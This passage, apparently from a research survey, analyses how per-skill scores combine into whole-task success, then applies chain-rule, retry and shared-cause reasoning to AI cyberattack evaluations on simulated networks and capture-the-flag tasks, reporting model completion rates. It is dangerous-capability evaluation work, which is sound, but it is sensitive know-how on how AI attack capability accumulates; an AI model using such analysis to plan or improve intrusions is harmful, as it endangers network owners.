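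Liu and colleagues chose DINA because hard mathematics problems often require several skills at once. The estimated slip parameter averages about one half, so a model classified as having every required skill still fails about half the time. This may be because the list of skills is incomplete, as in the earlier Q-matrix example, or because the models have only partly mastered some skills. The skill profiles also add little to a ranking, since the models' average mastery has a rank correlation of 0.96 with their accuracy.

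Zhang and colleagues predicted answers to new questions much better than their baselines, which all scored about 0.5, but those baselines were very weak. The researchers set the difficulty of every new question to the same value, so a baseline with a single ability per model had to give each model the same chance of success on all of them. Knowing which questions involve multi-step problem solving could improve the predictions simply because those questions are harder for every model. A better baseline would predict each question's difficulty from its skill labels and use the same difficulty for all 41 models.

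Arda and colleagues compared their method, SkillEval, with stronger alternatives. On familiar questions, a statistical model with one ability and a separate difficulty and slope for each question reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for SkillEval. SkillEval scored lower partly because it has to estimate difficulty from the question's text. On new questions, a method with hundreds of unnamed dimensions reached 0.75, compared with 0.72 for SkillEval.

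SkillEval's profiles are useful in other ways. They barely changed when the researchers retrained the method, while the unnamed dimensions changed each time. When Arda and colleagues used the profiles to pick a model for each new question, the chosen models got 65.7% right, compared with 61.6% for the best single model. This suggests the profiles contain some information that a single ranking doesn't.

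The neural networks in the last two studies can learn many rules for combining skills, with the only firm restriction being that more of a skill never lowers the predicted chance of success. Neither team reports which rule its network learned. Researchers could use SkillEval's data to fit DINA, an additive model and the general G-DINA model with the same Q-matrix and see which best predicts held-out answers. But the Q-matrix lists only 1.5 skills per question on average, and the rules differ only on questions with at least two.

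### How to separate the rules

A better test would measure success on each part of a task alone, then on tasks that combine the same parts, with one part made harder at a time. Suppose a task has two parts, and a system succeeds on the easy version of each 95% of the time and on the hard version 60% of the time.

| Combined task | Average | Minimum | Independent product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts easy | 95% | 95% | 90% |
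| One part hard | 78% | 60% | 57% |
| Both parts hard | 60% | 60% | 36% |

Averaging predicts two equal drops in success, the minimum predicts one large drop and then none, and the product predicts a drop of the same proportion each time. These patterns would remain even if having to combine the parts cut every success rate by a fifth. CrossEval can't correct for this effect because it has only one set of prompts for each pair. With 100 tasks in each row, the standard error would be at most 5 percentage points, so the last row could easily distinguish the product from the other two rules.

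The test also needs systems with opposite profiles, one weak at the first part and another weak at the second. Under the minimum rule, making the first part slightly harder should hurt only the first system. If both systems do worse by similar amounts, performance doesn't depend only on the weakest part. If every system is weak at the same part, as the real profiles described earlier suggest, researchers can't tell a bottleneck from a part that is simply hard.

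Researchers can create such profiles by supplying or removing one ability. Huang and colleagues supplied an ability but didn't remove one. For questions about whether a situation can ever arise, they gave a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters a complete, verified list of the reachable situations, and its accuracy rose from 57% to 70%. Across the whole set of questions, its estimated second ability rose and the first didn't clearly change. Irrelevant text of the same length didn't change accuracy, and a misleading list lowered it by 23 percentage points.

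Testing the combination rule would also require a way to supply the first ability, so that performance could be compared with no help, each kind of help alone, and both together. Under the minimum rule, helping with the stronger ability achieves nothing until the weaker one has caught up. Under an additive rule, each kind of help raises the log-odds of success by the same amount with or without the other. Running the parts in separate calls, as in *When Skills Fail to Compose*, would show how much of any remaining failure comes from joining them.

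### Whether human skill lists fit AI systems

Prunty and colleagues raised the concern that an AI system may do workplace tasks differently from a person, and the same concern applies to these skill lists. Zhang and colleagues adapted the thinking skills in Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals for students, to behaviour they could observe in models. For SkillEval, three annotators checked 780 of the links between skills and questions and accepted 84% of them. They judged whether a question requires the skill, which doesn't establish that a model uses it.

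Some results suggest that the fit is poor. Huang and colleagues needed only two abilities to describe performance on eight kinds of planning question. On one kind, models got 69% right when choosing from several answers and about 3% when writing their own, so a single label for the skill hides a large difference. Liu and colleagues found that the models' answers sometimes contradicted the labels derived from the text. The label for one problem, about two quadratic equations with a shared root, changed from complex numbers to solving equations and the range of functions. That correction assumes that DINA is right, so it isn't independent evidence about how models work.

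A model may also skip a step that people need. *When Skills Fail to Compose* cites research which found that models can compute a two-step function with or without computing the intermediate value. A model that doesn't compute it could fail a test of the first step and still get the final answer right, so the first step would not be a required skill for that model.

A skill list can be useful without describing what happens inside a model. SkillEval's profiles help people choose between models even if the models solve problems in unfamiliar ways. The list's accuracy matters much more when an evaluator argues that a model can't do a dangerous task because it lacks a required skill. That argument fails if the model has another way to do the task, so the evaluator needs evidence from whole-task tests of systems that lack the skill.

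## How the steps of a cyberattack combine into success or failure

A cyberattack looks like a conjunctive task, since an attacker who can't get into a network can't steal anything from it. Security specialists describe attacks as chains of stages. The defence company Lockheed Martin's well-known version has seven: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) builds Google DeepMind's method for testing AI models around this chain. MITRE ATT&CK, a more detailed catalogue of attackers' behaviour, lists 14 goals an attacker may pursue during an attack.

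### Multiplying the stages

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 attempts get through the first stage of an attack, 300 of those get through the second, and 210 of those get through the third. The overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21. In general, if S_k means success at stage k, the chance of completing an attack with n stages is

P = P(S_1) × P(S_2 | S_1) × … × P(S_n | S_1, …, S_(n−1))

The vertical bar means "given", so every factor after the first is the chance of passing a stage for an attacker who has already passed the earlier ones. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that this formula is the chain rule of probability. It is exact even when the stages depend on one another, as long as the attack requires every stage.

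If the scores of System A (90, 90 and 10) and System B (63 on all three) were success rates of this kind, A would complete 8.1% of attacks and B 25%. The product of the rates is their geometric mean raised to the power of the number of stages, so both rank systems in the same order for a given chain. But each extra stage that can fail lowers the product.

Long chains therefore need very reliable steps. The table assumes 32 equally hard steps, the number in a simulated network attack that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test models.

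| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

Two of these completion rates come from AISI tests. Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A month later, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). If every step were equally hard, reducing the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would be enough to double the completion rate. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues warn in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) that this effect can make a capability appear to emerge suddenly.

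Multiplying stage rates lets evaluators estimate success rates that are too low to measure easily by running the whole attack. A system that passes each of four stages 10% of the time completes the whole attack about once in 10,000 attempts, so an evaluator could run it thousands of times without seeing a success. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed starting the system from a prepared position at each stage, measuring its success rate there, and multiplying the rates. With 100 runs per stage, the evaluator would see about ten successes at each. However, a success rate from a prepared position may differ from the conditional probability in the formula.

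### Retries

An attacker who fails at a stage can often try again. If each try has a 50% chance of success, the chance of passing the stage within five independent tries is 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%. An attack with seven such stages succeeds 0.8% of the time with one try per stage and 80% of the time with five.

This calculation assumes that a failure costs the attacker only the try itself. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show how much depends on what a failure erases. Suppose an attacker has B tries in total and a chance p of passing each of k stages on any one try. If overall success is unlikely, its probability is roughly

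(Bp)^k / k! if the attacker keeps all progress after a failure

B p^k if every failure sends the attacker back to the start

An attacker's chance of success can depend heavily on whether a failure erases earlier progress. Suppose an attack has four stages, each try at a stage has a 10% chance of success, and the attacker gets 40 tries in total. An attacker who keeps all progress has a 58% chance of completing the attack, compared with 0.3% for one who starts again after every failure.

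Whether a failure erases the model's progress also affects how reassuring a series of failures is. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 test in which a model failed all ten tries at each of four stages. If every failure sends the model back to the start, these results give 97.5% confidence that the model has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 185 tries. If the model keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only 10 tries. Both figures assume that the model does no better in real use than from the prepared starting positions in the test, and that there is no other route to completing the task.

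Real attacks usually fall between these extremes. An attacker may keep a stolen password after a later step fails, but a failure that alerts the defenders can end the attack.

Retries also cost money. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, recommends reporting the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate. In its example, if a model became 100 times cheaper to run, an attack that used to cost $100,000 would cost $1,000, even if the model was no better at any stage.

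### Alternative routes

A stage that an attacker can pass in several ways is disjunctive. If two routes succeed independently with probabilities of 60% and 40%, an attacker who can try both gets through with probability 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.4), or 76%. Anterola and colleagues use this formula to calculate the chance of getting into a network, which an attacker might do by deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw.

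*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a stage where the attacker has time for only one of the routes. The chance of passing is then 60% for an attacker who knows which route is better and 50% for one who picks at random.

The chance of success also depends on whether the attacker can switch routes between stages. Suppose an attack has two stages, each with two routes that work half the time. If any route through the first stage can lead to any route through the second, the attacker has a 75% chance at each stage and a 56% chance overall. If each route through the first stage leads to only one route through the second, the attacker has two separate chains with a 25% chance each, and a 44% chance that at least one works.

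Højmark and colleagues tested how much alternative routes to a solution matter. They used ten tasks, mostly from a benchmark of multi-step problems for AI assistants, and two OpenAI models of the time. For each task, they ran the model 100 times from start to finish and 100 times at each intermediate milestone. When they counted a run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, the product of the milestone success rates was an accurate estimate of the true success rate, which fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval on only one task. When they counted every run that ended with the right answer, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the product was consistently too low.

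The chosen tasks had steps that depended heavily on one another, which should have favoured the product, but models often reached the answer without following the prescribed sequence. None of these tasks was a cyberattack, but attackers have at least as much freedom to improvise, so a product based on a single planned route will often understate their chances of success.

### Shared causes

Suppose an attacker always passes all seven stages against the half of companies that are badly protected, and fails every stage against the rest. An evaluator who tests each stage separately across all the companies will measure a 50% success rate at each stage. Multiplying the seven rates gives an overall success rate of 0.8%, but the attacker succeeds against half of the companies.

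The chain rule still works here if the evaluator uses the probability of passing each stage given that the attacker passed the earlier ones. An attacker who passes the first stage must have picked a badly protected company and will pass the other six, so the chance of success is 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a two-stage version in which a hidden factor makes every try succeed or every try fail. If the chance of a favourable factor is r, the attack succeeds with probability r, not r².

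*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that a mean pass rate doesn't show how success probabilities vary across tasks. An average of 50% could mean that attacks on every company succeed half the time, or that they always succeed against half the companies and never against the rest.

| | Every company falls half the time | Half of the companies always fall |
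|---|---|---|
| One stage, one try | 50% | 50% |
| One stage, five tries | 97% | 50% |
| Seven stages, one try each | 0.8% | 50% |

A shared cause therefore helps an attacker who needs every stage to succeed and hurts an attacker who needs just one of several tries or routes to work. For example, a second route into a network doesn't help if the same security team has blocked both.

When an evaluator knows only the success rate of each stage, the success rate of the whole chain could be as high as the lowest stage rate. It could be as low as the sum of the rates minus n − 1, where n is the number of stages, or zero if that is negative. For seven stages at 50% each, the range is 0% to 50%. For seven stages at 95% each, it is 65% to 95%, and the chain's rate would be 70% if the stages were independent. The lowest stage rate, which earlier sections treated as a very strict summary score, is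 therefore the upper limit on the attacker's success rate.

Dependence between steps can also work against the attacker. Murray and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets into a network but leaves identifying information behind, which makes a later stage harder. Success rates measured from clean starting positions would not reflect this, so multiplying them would overestimate the attacker's chance of success.

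### Agents that pool their skills

Attackers can also divide the stages among themselves. Suppose System C has success rates of 10%, 10% and 90%, making it strong where System A is weak. Alone, A completes 8.1% of attacks and C completes 0.9%. If A handles the first two stages and C handles the third, together they complete 73%, provided the handover succeeds. An evaluator who tested the two systems separately could easily conclude that neither posed much of a threat.

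Criminals already divide up the steps of an attack. Murray and colleagues describe brokers who steal login details and sell them to other criminals, who may use them for ransomware. AI agents can also work together, and Irregular notes that a swarm of them recently kept up an intrusion for several days.

Adding more copies of the same agent helps much less than independent tries would. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, studied teams of up to 30 agents, using 13 small open models. They borrowed their task types from the psychologist Ivan Steiner, who classified group tasks by how members' contributions combine. On a disjunctive task, one member with the right answer is enough, provided that the group recognises it. If each of N members independently has a chance p of being right, at least one of them will be right with probability

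1 − (1 − p)^N

On a set of primary-school mathematics problems, a single agent answered 34.3% correctly on average. If 30 agents had failed independently, at least one would almost always have been right. In fact, at least one was right on only 54.4% of the problems, because copies of a model tend to fail on the same ones. Letting the agents vote barely improved on a single agent's accuracy. The models usually had to answer before reasoning, which lowered their accuracy.

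Voting matters less in a cyberattack, where an agent can often see whether a step has worked. Teams of different models beat their average member on the disjunctive tasks but did not beat their strongest member, and this result is more relevant to cyberattacks. But every member attempted the whole problem, and Fortuna and Bertalanič left conjunctive tasks for future work, so their results don't show how well agents would do if each took the stages it was best at.

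### A product of 0.084 and a result of 0.60

Anterola and colleagues published two very different success rates for an attack on a company's network. To illustrate the chain product, they multiply these stage rates:

| Stage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Initial access (getting into the network) | 0.60 |
| Execution (running the attacker's code) | 0.50 |
| Privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions) | 0.70 |
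| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 0.65 |
| Collection (gathering data) | 0.90 |
| Exfiltration (taking the data out) | 0.85 |
| Impact (achieving the final aim) | 0.80 |
| **Product** | **0.084** |

Their harm calculations instead use 0.60, the rate at which the newer Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network (6 of 10 attempts). They call the two numbers "estimates of the same quantity", note that one is about seven times the other, and leave the difference as an open question.

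But Murray and colleagues estimated the stage rates for human ransomware groups with little or no help from AI, whereas the 0.60 is the success rate of an AI model working by itself.

The targets also differ. Murray and colleagues had in mind small and medium-sized firms with ordinary defences, such as antivirus software and some monitoring. AISI gave the model access to a network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A ransomware group also wants to be paid, but the simulated attack ends when the model has taken over the network. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this difference in aims. When they varied the rates for lateral movement and exfiltration, the hardest stages of the simulated attack, the product only moved between about 0.05 and 0.12.

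A fairer comparison leaves out initial access, which the model didn't have to achieve, and the final impact of a ransomware attack. It also includes two stages that Murray and colleagues list but Anterola and colleagues omit: discovery, or finding out what is on the network (85%), and command and control (90%).

| Stages multiplied | Product |
|---|---|
| The seven stages above | 0.084 |
| Without initial access and impact | 0.17 |
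| Also adding discovery and command and control | 0.13 |
| Also leaving out execution | 0.27 |

The last row is a rough attempt to account for the missing defenders, because Murray and colleagues based the 50% for execution largely on the chance that security software or staff would catch the attacker. Part of the gap remains in every row.

Some of what remains could be chance. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from 0.26 to 0.88, at 95% confidence. The earlier version's three in ten are compatible with 0.07 to 0.65, which includes 0.084.

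The stage rates are also very uncertain. Murray and colleagues gave a low, a most likely and a high value for each of the seven stages. Multiplying the low values gives 0.2% and multiplying the high ones gives 45%, though the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Murray and colleagues warn that combining the most likely values directly, as in the 0.084 figure, is statistically unsound, and they draw random samples from the full range of estimates instead.

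So the difference between 0.084 and 0.60 is weak evidence about whether multiplying stage success rates predicts the success rate of full attempts. Researchers could test this by starting the same model from prepared positions at each stage of the same simulated network, multiplying its success rates, and comparing the product with its success rate on full attempts.

### Finding the bottleneck

When stage rates multiply, raising any stage's success rate by a given proportion raises the overall rate by the same proportion. A weak stage matters more only because it has more room to improve. In the list of seven stages, making execution always succeed would double the overall rate, while making collection always succeed would raise it by 11%. For a similar reason, Murray and colleagues save their experts' time by not asking how AI would change stages where attackers already succeed at least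 85% of the time. Perfecting such a stage could raise the overall rate by at most 18%.

Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks in the resources an attack requires instead of in success rates. They used more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents, to choose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and denial of service. For each kind, they used incident records and experts' estimates to find the stages that take attackers the most time, effort and expertise. They then chose tests to show how much AI could reduce what those stages require. Defenders can use the results to decide which stages need more protection.

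Unlike success rates, the times taken by each stage add up, so a day saved on one stage makes up for a day lost on another. Total time is therefore compensatory even when the attack itself is conjunctive. But a long stage limits how much speeding up the others can shorten the attack. If one stage takes 60 days of a 100-day attack, making all the other stages instant would leave 60 days of work. Cutting the 60-day stage to six days would reduce the total to 46, and another stage might then become the bottleneck.

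The least reliable stage of an attack may not be the most expensive. If an attacker can retry as often as needed, a stage that works 10% of the time and costs $1 per try will cost $10 on average, while a stage that works 90% of the time and costs $9,000 per try will cost $10,000. Ranking the stages by success rate would make the first one look like the bottleneck, even though it adds little to the total cost.

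The early test results are now mainly of historical interest. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, including one of the 12 hardest, and Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI was mostly helping attackers work faster and at a larger scale. About a year later, Mythos Preview was completing all 32 steps of AISI's attack. The cost analysis remains useful because it doesn't depend on how good a particular model is.

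### Scoring the difficulty of an attack

In Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, published in 2026, the hardest parts of an attack count the most. Evaluators first split the attack into steps and rate how much difficulty each step presents in five areas: finding software flaws, exploiting them, gathering information, deceiving people and avoiding detection. The ratings normally run from 0 to 10. A newcomer to security research could usually manage anything below 4, while a 9 or above requires top experts. The score for a step with ratings c_1 to c_5 is

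step score = ln(e^(c_1) + … + e^(c_5) − 4)

Subtracting 4 gives a step with zeros in all five areas a score of zero. A step with ratings of 3.0 and 1.9 and zeros elsewhere scores 3.2, so the easier part adds very little. Two ratings of 3.0 give 3.7.

The same formula combines the scores of n steps, s_1 to s_n, into a score for the whole attack. Irregular then adds a fifth of a separate rating, o, for the planning needed to hold the operation together:

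attack score = o/5 + ln(e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n) − (n − 1))

The SOLVE+ formula is closely related to the soft minimum that Prunty and colleagues used, which gives more weight to the smallest margins, much as SOLVE+ does to the hardest steps. The main difference is that the soft minimum averages over the requirements, while SOLVE+ adds them up, so a longer attack gets a higher difficulty score even if none of its steps is harder. Ten steps that each score 3.0 combine to 5.3 before the planning term, and one step of 6.0 with nine of 3.0 combines to 6.4.

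Irregular's own example shows that the many easier steps can add a lot to an attack's difficulty. Irregular scored the difficulty of a ten-step exercise based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely linked to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scored 3.4, which is within a newcomer's reach, but the whole attack scored 5.4, which calls for an experienced researcher. The other nine steps added about 1.2 points, and planning added 0.8.

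The formula would closely match the chain product if the difficulty scores were on the scale of the Rasch model described earlier. Someone with an ability of 6 would pass a step of difficulty 3 about 95% of the time and complete ten such steps in a row 62% of the time. Treating the chain as a single step with the combined score of 5.3 gives 67%. The two figures are close because, when failures are rare, the chance of failing somewhere in the chain is roughly the sum of the chances of failing at each step. But Irregular hasn't calibrated its scale this way. It describes each extra point only as a "semi-exponential" increase in difficulty, and the weight of one fifth for planning is currently its best estimate from its own data.

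SOLVE+ scores the difficulty of tasks, not the ability of models. Evaluators assign the scores before they test any system, based on what a person would find hard. Irregular suggests that a model that completes an expert-level step gives its user expert-level ability. That is reasonable for that step, but it may not hold for another step with the same score, which could require a different skill. A step that is hard for people may also be easy for a model, or the reverse. A SOLVE+ score therefore can't replace running the model on the whole attack and counting how often it succeeds.

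## What simulated networks measured that isolated hacking tasks did not

Most tests of AI hacking ability are capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained exercises in which a system proves it has broken into something by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each task tests one skill or a few. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a system can attempt a whole attack, so evaluators can count complete successes without choosing a rule for combining scores from individual steps. AISI has given many of the same models both kinds of test.

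### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) tested models on two AISI ranges. The Last Ones, the 32-step attack from the previous section, targets a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. The model starts with access to the network and tries to take over all of it. AISI usually estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, although the paper gives 14. Cooling Tower has seven steps and ends at an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery.

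A model's score is the number of steps it completes before it runs out of tokens, the chunks of text it reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models find out whether they have reached the final goal but get no feedback on partial progress.

Folkerts and colleagues compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

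The best run on The Last Ones completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but those steps represent only about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need, or 43%. The ten steps it did not complete would each take an expert about three times as long, on average. The number of steps therefore overstates how much of the attack a model has completed.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

In April 2026, AISI reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025. On The Last Ones, the model completed an average of 22 steps of the attack and finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished.

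| Measure | Mythos Preview (first version) | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level isolated tasks | More than 85% | Similar |
| Average steps completed | 22 | 16 |
| Average steps in unfinished runs | About 18 | 16 |
| Complete attacks | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The third row can be calculated from the other two results on the range. Ten runs averaging 22 steps make 220 steps, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. That leaves 124 steps for the other seven runs, or 17.7 each. When Mythos Preview failed, it got less than two steps further than Opus 4.6 on average. Most of its six-step lead came from the three complete runs.

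Mythos Preview clearly led its rivals on hard isolated tasks, but not on easier ones. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*, the source of the comparison on apprentice-level tasks, concluded that it was not dramatically better on isolated tasks. That was true of the easier tasks, where all the strong models scored highly. On the expert tasks, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 68.6% for Mythos Preview (slightly below AISI's April figure), 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6. These scores couldn't show whether the lead was large enough for Mythos Preview to complete a whole attack.

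Opus 4.6 failed on The Last Ones despite succeeding on other isolated tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reused capture-the-flag tasks that people had attempted with the help of 2025 chatbots. Those participants had eight hours and almost never solved the harder tasks, even when they had technical backgrounds. Claude Code, an agent that can run commands on a computer, solved every task in under an hour using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, at a total cost of less than $20. This is good evidence that such tasks no longer require expertise, but the study didn't include any whole operations, so it can't show whether success on the tasks predicts success on a network.

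By May 2026, isolated tasks could hardly distinguish between the best models. AISI had six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

### What ten attempts can show

Later models completed The Last Ones more often. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each completion rate.

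| Model | Reported | Complete attacks | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 8 of 10 | 44–97% |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Digital Watch reports two completions for GPT-5.5 instead of three, which would make the compatible range 3% to 56%. AISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Opus 5 result appears in Anthropic's system card for the model, which onyxdigital quotes in *It was in the system card*.

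Ten attempts are enough to tell a very reliable model from one that nearly always fails, but not to measure smaller differences. If Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, there would be about a one in ten chance that all three successes belonged to Mythos Preview. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between three and six completions more than a third of the time. Evaluators would need about 40 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between zero and six completions only about 1% of the time.

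These intervals account only for chance variation between repeated attempts on the same network. A 60% completion rate on The Last Ones doesn't mean that a model could take control of 60% of similar companies' networks. To estimate that share, evaluators would need to test the model on many different networks.

The results also depend on the token budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so some of its failed runs might have succeeded with more. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher performance at large budgets, so a test with a small budget can understate how far they have advanced.

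### Why average steps is not an average of skills

In an attack whose steps come in a fixed order, the average number of steps completed is

average steps = P(S_1) + P(S_1 and S_2) + … + P(S_1 and S_2 and … and S_n)

where S_k again means success at step k. Each term after the first is the chance of passing several steps in a row. The first step affects every term, while the last step affects only one. The order of the steps can therefore change a system's score even if its skills stay the same.

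Suppose the scores of System A and System B from the earlier sections are independent success rates on three steps.

| System | Success rates in order | Average rate | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weakest step last | 90%, 90%, 10% | 63.3% | 1.79 | 8.1% |
| A, weakest step first | 10%, 90%, 90% | 63.3% | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| B | 63%, 63%, 63% | 63% | 1.28 | 25% |

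A completes more steps than B on average if A's weak step comes last, and far fewer if it comes first. A's average skill and completion rate are the same in both cases.

Real results also show that models with similar averages can have different completion rates. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, only one more than Opus 4.6, but it completed the attack in one of its ten runs. The other nine runs averaged about 15 steps.

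A run that stalls after step 11 of The Last Ones shows that the model completed 11 steps and failed the next one, but it provides no evidence about the 20 steps after that. The average number of steps completed counts all 20 as failures.

The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A month later, the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so it could handle the industrial steps. The earlier version may have been able to handle them too, since the improvement could have come entirely from better performance on the IT sections.

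### Starting a model partway through

Evaluators can observe the skills needed in later stages by starting a model from a prepared position, a method Phuong and colleagues proposed for measuring low success rates. Ten extra runs that started Mythos Preview at the industrial equipment would have given AISI ten direct observations of a skill that the ordinary runs never tested. The Last Ones already skips the initial access stage in this way.

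Prepared positions could also help explain why a model stalls. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that the model may have lacked the hacking skill for one step or been unable to keep a long operation going. Starting it afresh at step 12 would help separate these explanations. If it passed the step easily, the problem was probably the length of the operation, whereas if it still failed, it probably lacked the skill.

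A test that starts partway through an attack has to give the model what an attacker would have by then, such as stolen passwords and knowledge of the network. Leaving these out would make the later steps too hard, while extra clues would make them too easy. Such clues can easily get in by accident. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model use progress that a different model had left on the same target.

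*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) varied how much information six AI systems received in hints. One set of tasks involved 110 security flaws in 15 real web applications. The other involved eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, most of them decoys.

On the web applications, the main bottleneck was finding the flaws. GPT-5.5, the model in the best system, found 35% of flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Telling systems which pages had flaws raised success by up to 22 percentage points. Also telling them the type of each flaw helped less, and not consistently. With both hints, the best system's success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0%.

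Several AI systems benefited little from a map of the machines on the simulated networks. More concrete hints, such as specific flaws or the location of leaked passwords, raised the best system's score from 31.7% to 46.3%. It still failed on more than half of the targets even when told about their weaknesses, so finding flaws can't have been the only bottleneck.

### How well isolated scores predicted whole attacks

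AgentCyberRange scores web applications and internal networks separately. In a web task, a system looks for flaws in a single application. In a network task, it has to take over an exposed entry machine, usually through a web or network service, and then spread to other machines. Researchers can therefore compare how well a system breaks into one application with how well it does the longer job of taking over a network.

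| Model | Web applications | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

The web scores predicted the models' order on the networks almost perfectly, but not the size of the gaps between them. GPT-5.5 was only 1.5 points ahead of Opus 4.7 on web applications and nearly 17 points ahead on networks. The order is also less certain than these scores suggest, because they are averages over three attempts, and on the first attempt at the networks, Qwen and GLM both beat Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also refused to continue in 12 trials, which the researchers excluded. The network scores measure progress machine by machine, so GPT-5.5's 31.7% isn't the rate at which it took over whole networks.

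In one simulated network, the systems had to break into a company wiki, find passwords there, use them to read another application's source code, and exploit a flaw in that code. They got into the wiki but got no further because they didn't search it systematically for passwords. An isolated test of breaking into the wiki would have counted this as a success. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for this kind of work, also failed to complete the full sequence.

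AISI found a similar pattern in downloadable models. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on isolated tasks at all four difficulty levels, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on isolated tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5 on the range. Different token budgets probably don't explain this, because each model still matched the same rival when AISI raised the limit on isolated tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than isolated tasks.

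Isolated tests can also make a model look less capable than it is. In the joint UK–US evaluation, Kimi K3 tried to exploit 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the leading models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3 still completed The Last Ones once, because there were easier ways through the network. An evaluator who considered exploiting such flaws essential for attacking a company would have wrongly predicted that it couldn't.

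The largest contrast comes from two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares them on isolated tasks and on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage attacks. AISI later tested both on Zero Energy, its hardest range.

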